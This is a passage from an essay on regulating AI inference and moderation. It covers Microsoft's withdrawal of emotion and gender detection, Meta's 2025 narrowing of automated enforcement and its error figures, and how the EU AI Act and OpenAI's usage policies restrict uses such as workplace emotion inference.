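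Microsoft went further in June 2022, when it announced that its face service would stop inferring emotional states and identity attributes such as gender and age. It closed these features to new customers immediately and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Natasha Crampton, the company's head of responsible AI, cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups, and privacy. Her reasons, like those in the EU's preamble, concerned both reliability and rights.

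Microsoft later made a finer distinction, retiring emotion and gender detection but letting approved customers detect age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. Separating smiles from emotions fits the evidence, because a photograph can show that someone is smiling but not that they are happy. The EU made the same distinction when it exempted obvious expressions. Microsoft kept some of the withdrawn functions for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people. A blind user can benefit from a fallible guess about whether a friend looks pleased, and can check it by asking the friend.

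These withdrawals removed ready-made tools from two large suppliers, but Amazon's competing service still offered both gender and emotion labels. Amazon warned customers in its documentation that the emotion labels describe how a face looks, not what the person feels, and advised them not to use the gender labels to make decisions about individuals. Customers can ignore such a warning and may never read it, whereas a withdrawal means they have to change suppliers to keep using the labels, which some won't bother to do.

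### Meta narrows its automated enforcement

Meta restricted when its systems act rather than which labels they produce. On January 7, 2025, the company announced that automated enforcement on Facebook and Instagram would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. It would act on less severe violations only after someone reported a post. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals had been mistakes, and it raised the confidence its systems needed before removing a post.

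Meta's policy resembles the proposed rule, but it separates categories by severity rather than clarity. People disagree more about who is a terrorist than about whether many remarks are insults. Fraud has a legal definition, but it may be impossible to tell from a post advertising cheap concert tickets whether the tickets exist. Meta justified using automation for these categories by the greater harm of missing such content, rather than by how easy it is to identify. In the categories where Meta waits for a user report, a machine can still handle the report and make the decision.

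In its figures for the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the first rise to a spike in such posts in March, and the second partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

Removing less content would by itself account for some of the fall in mistakes. *Wired* calculated that Meta took down about a third less content worldwide than in the previous quarter. Suppose a platform used to remove 200 posts, 30 of them by mistake, and now removes 134, 15 of them by mistake. Mistakes have halved, but the error rate has fallen only from 15% to 11%, and the platform now leaves up 51 posts it would have been right to remove. Meta's real trade-off may have been better or worse, because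 the worldwide count includes huge amounts of spam and the estimate of mistakes covers only one country.

The figures for harmful content are also hard to compare over time, because Meta loosened its hate speech rules on the same day. A post that the new rules allow no longer counts as a violation, even if the people it targets find it just as hateful as before. Measured hate speech can therefore fall even if users see the same posts.

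Meta cut back automation less than its announcement implied. *Wired* reported that automated systems found about 97% of the hateful content removed from Instagram in that quarter, about one percentage point less than before. For bullying and harassment on Facebook, the share fell by nearly 12 points. Bullying often depends on a history between two people that a filter has no access to, so a report from the target supplies missing evidence. Reports are much less useful in a private group whose members all enjoy the abuse.

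### Models that can judge anything

Microsoft could retire emotion inference by switching off a function in one product, but a general-purpose model has no separate function to switch off. In May 2024, Microsoft's close partner OpenAI demonstrated a model that was shown a presenter's selfie and described him as happy and cheerful, without anyone having to build an emotion detector. Google's Gemini models will also describe people in photographs as men and women, more than four years after Google removed those labels from Cloud Vision.

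The AI Act mostly avoids this difficulty by banning particular purposes and uses. It allows a chatbot that can guess at feelings, but prohibits an employer from using it to judge how staff feel from their faces in a video meeting. The blind woman can keep her app, as can an actor who uses it to practise expressions, whereas a ban on the capability would take it from both of them.

A prohibited use of a chatbot is much harder to detect than a prohibited product, though. An inspector can test an emotion camera on a factory wall, but employees may see no sign that a manager has uploaded a recording of them to a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot sees the recording and the question, but often can't tell whether the user is appraising an employee or doing homework for a film course.

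Model companies have copied the legal approach into their terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid social scoring, predicting crimes solely from personal traits, and inferring emotions in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. The wording closely follows Article 5, but the policies apply to customers everywhere, including in countries that never adopted the European limits. Enforcement depends on the company's willingness to look for violations among more than a billion users.

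The EU's new ban on AI-generated intimate images combines a limit on use with a duty on the supplier. Under the amended Act, a company may not release a system intended to make such images. It also may not release one that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. So the supplier of a general-purpose image generator must do more than forbid this use in its terms and wait for complaints. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

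That approach suits intimate images because much of what makes them harmful is visible in the output. A filter can't detect consent, but it can block nearly all realistic nudes of real people while interfering with few legitimate uses. By contrast, the sentence "he looks irritated" is harmless in a description of a film but illegal in an employee's appraisal. A supplier that had to prevent the second use by filtering outputs would have to block the first as well.

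Supervision is also divided between supplier and user. The 2026 amendments gave the European Union's AI Office exclusive power, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both the model and the system. National authorities supervise the other businesses that use those systems. If an employer in Lyon uses an American company's chatbot to read its staff's moods, the French authorities would normally have to deal with the employer. Their best chance of finding out is probably a complaint from an employee.
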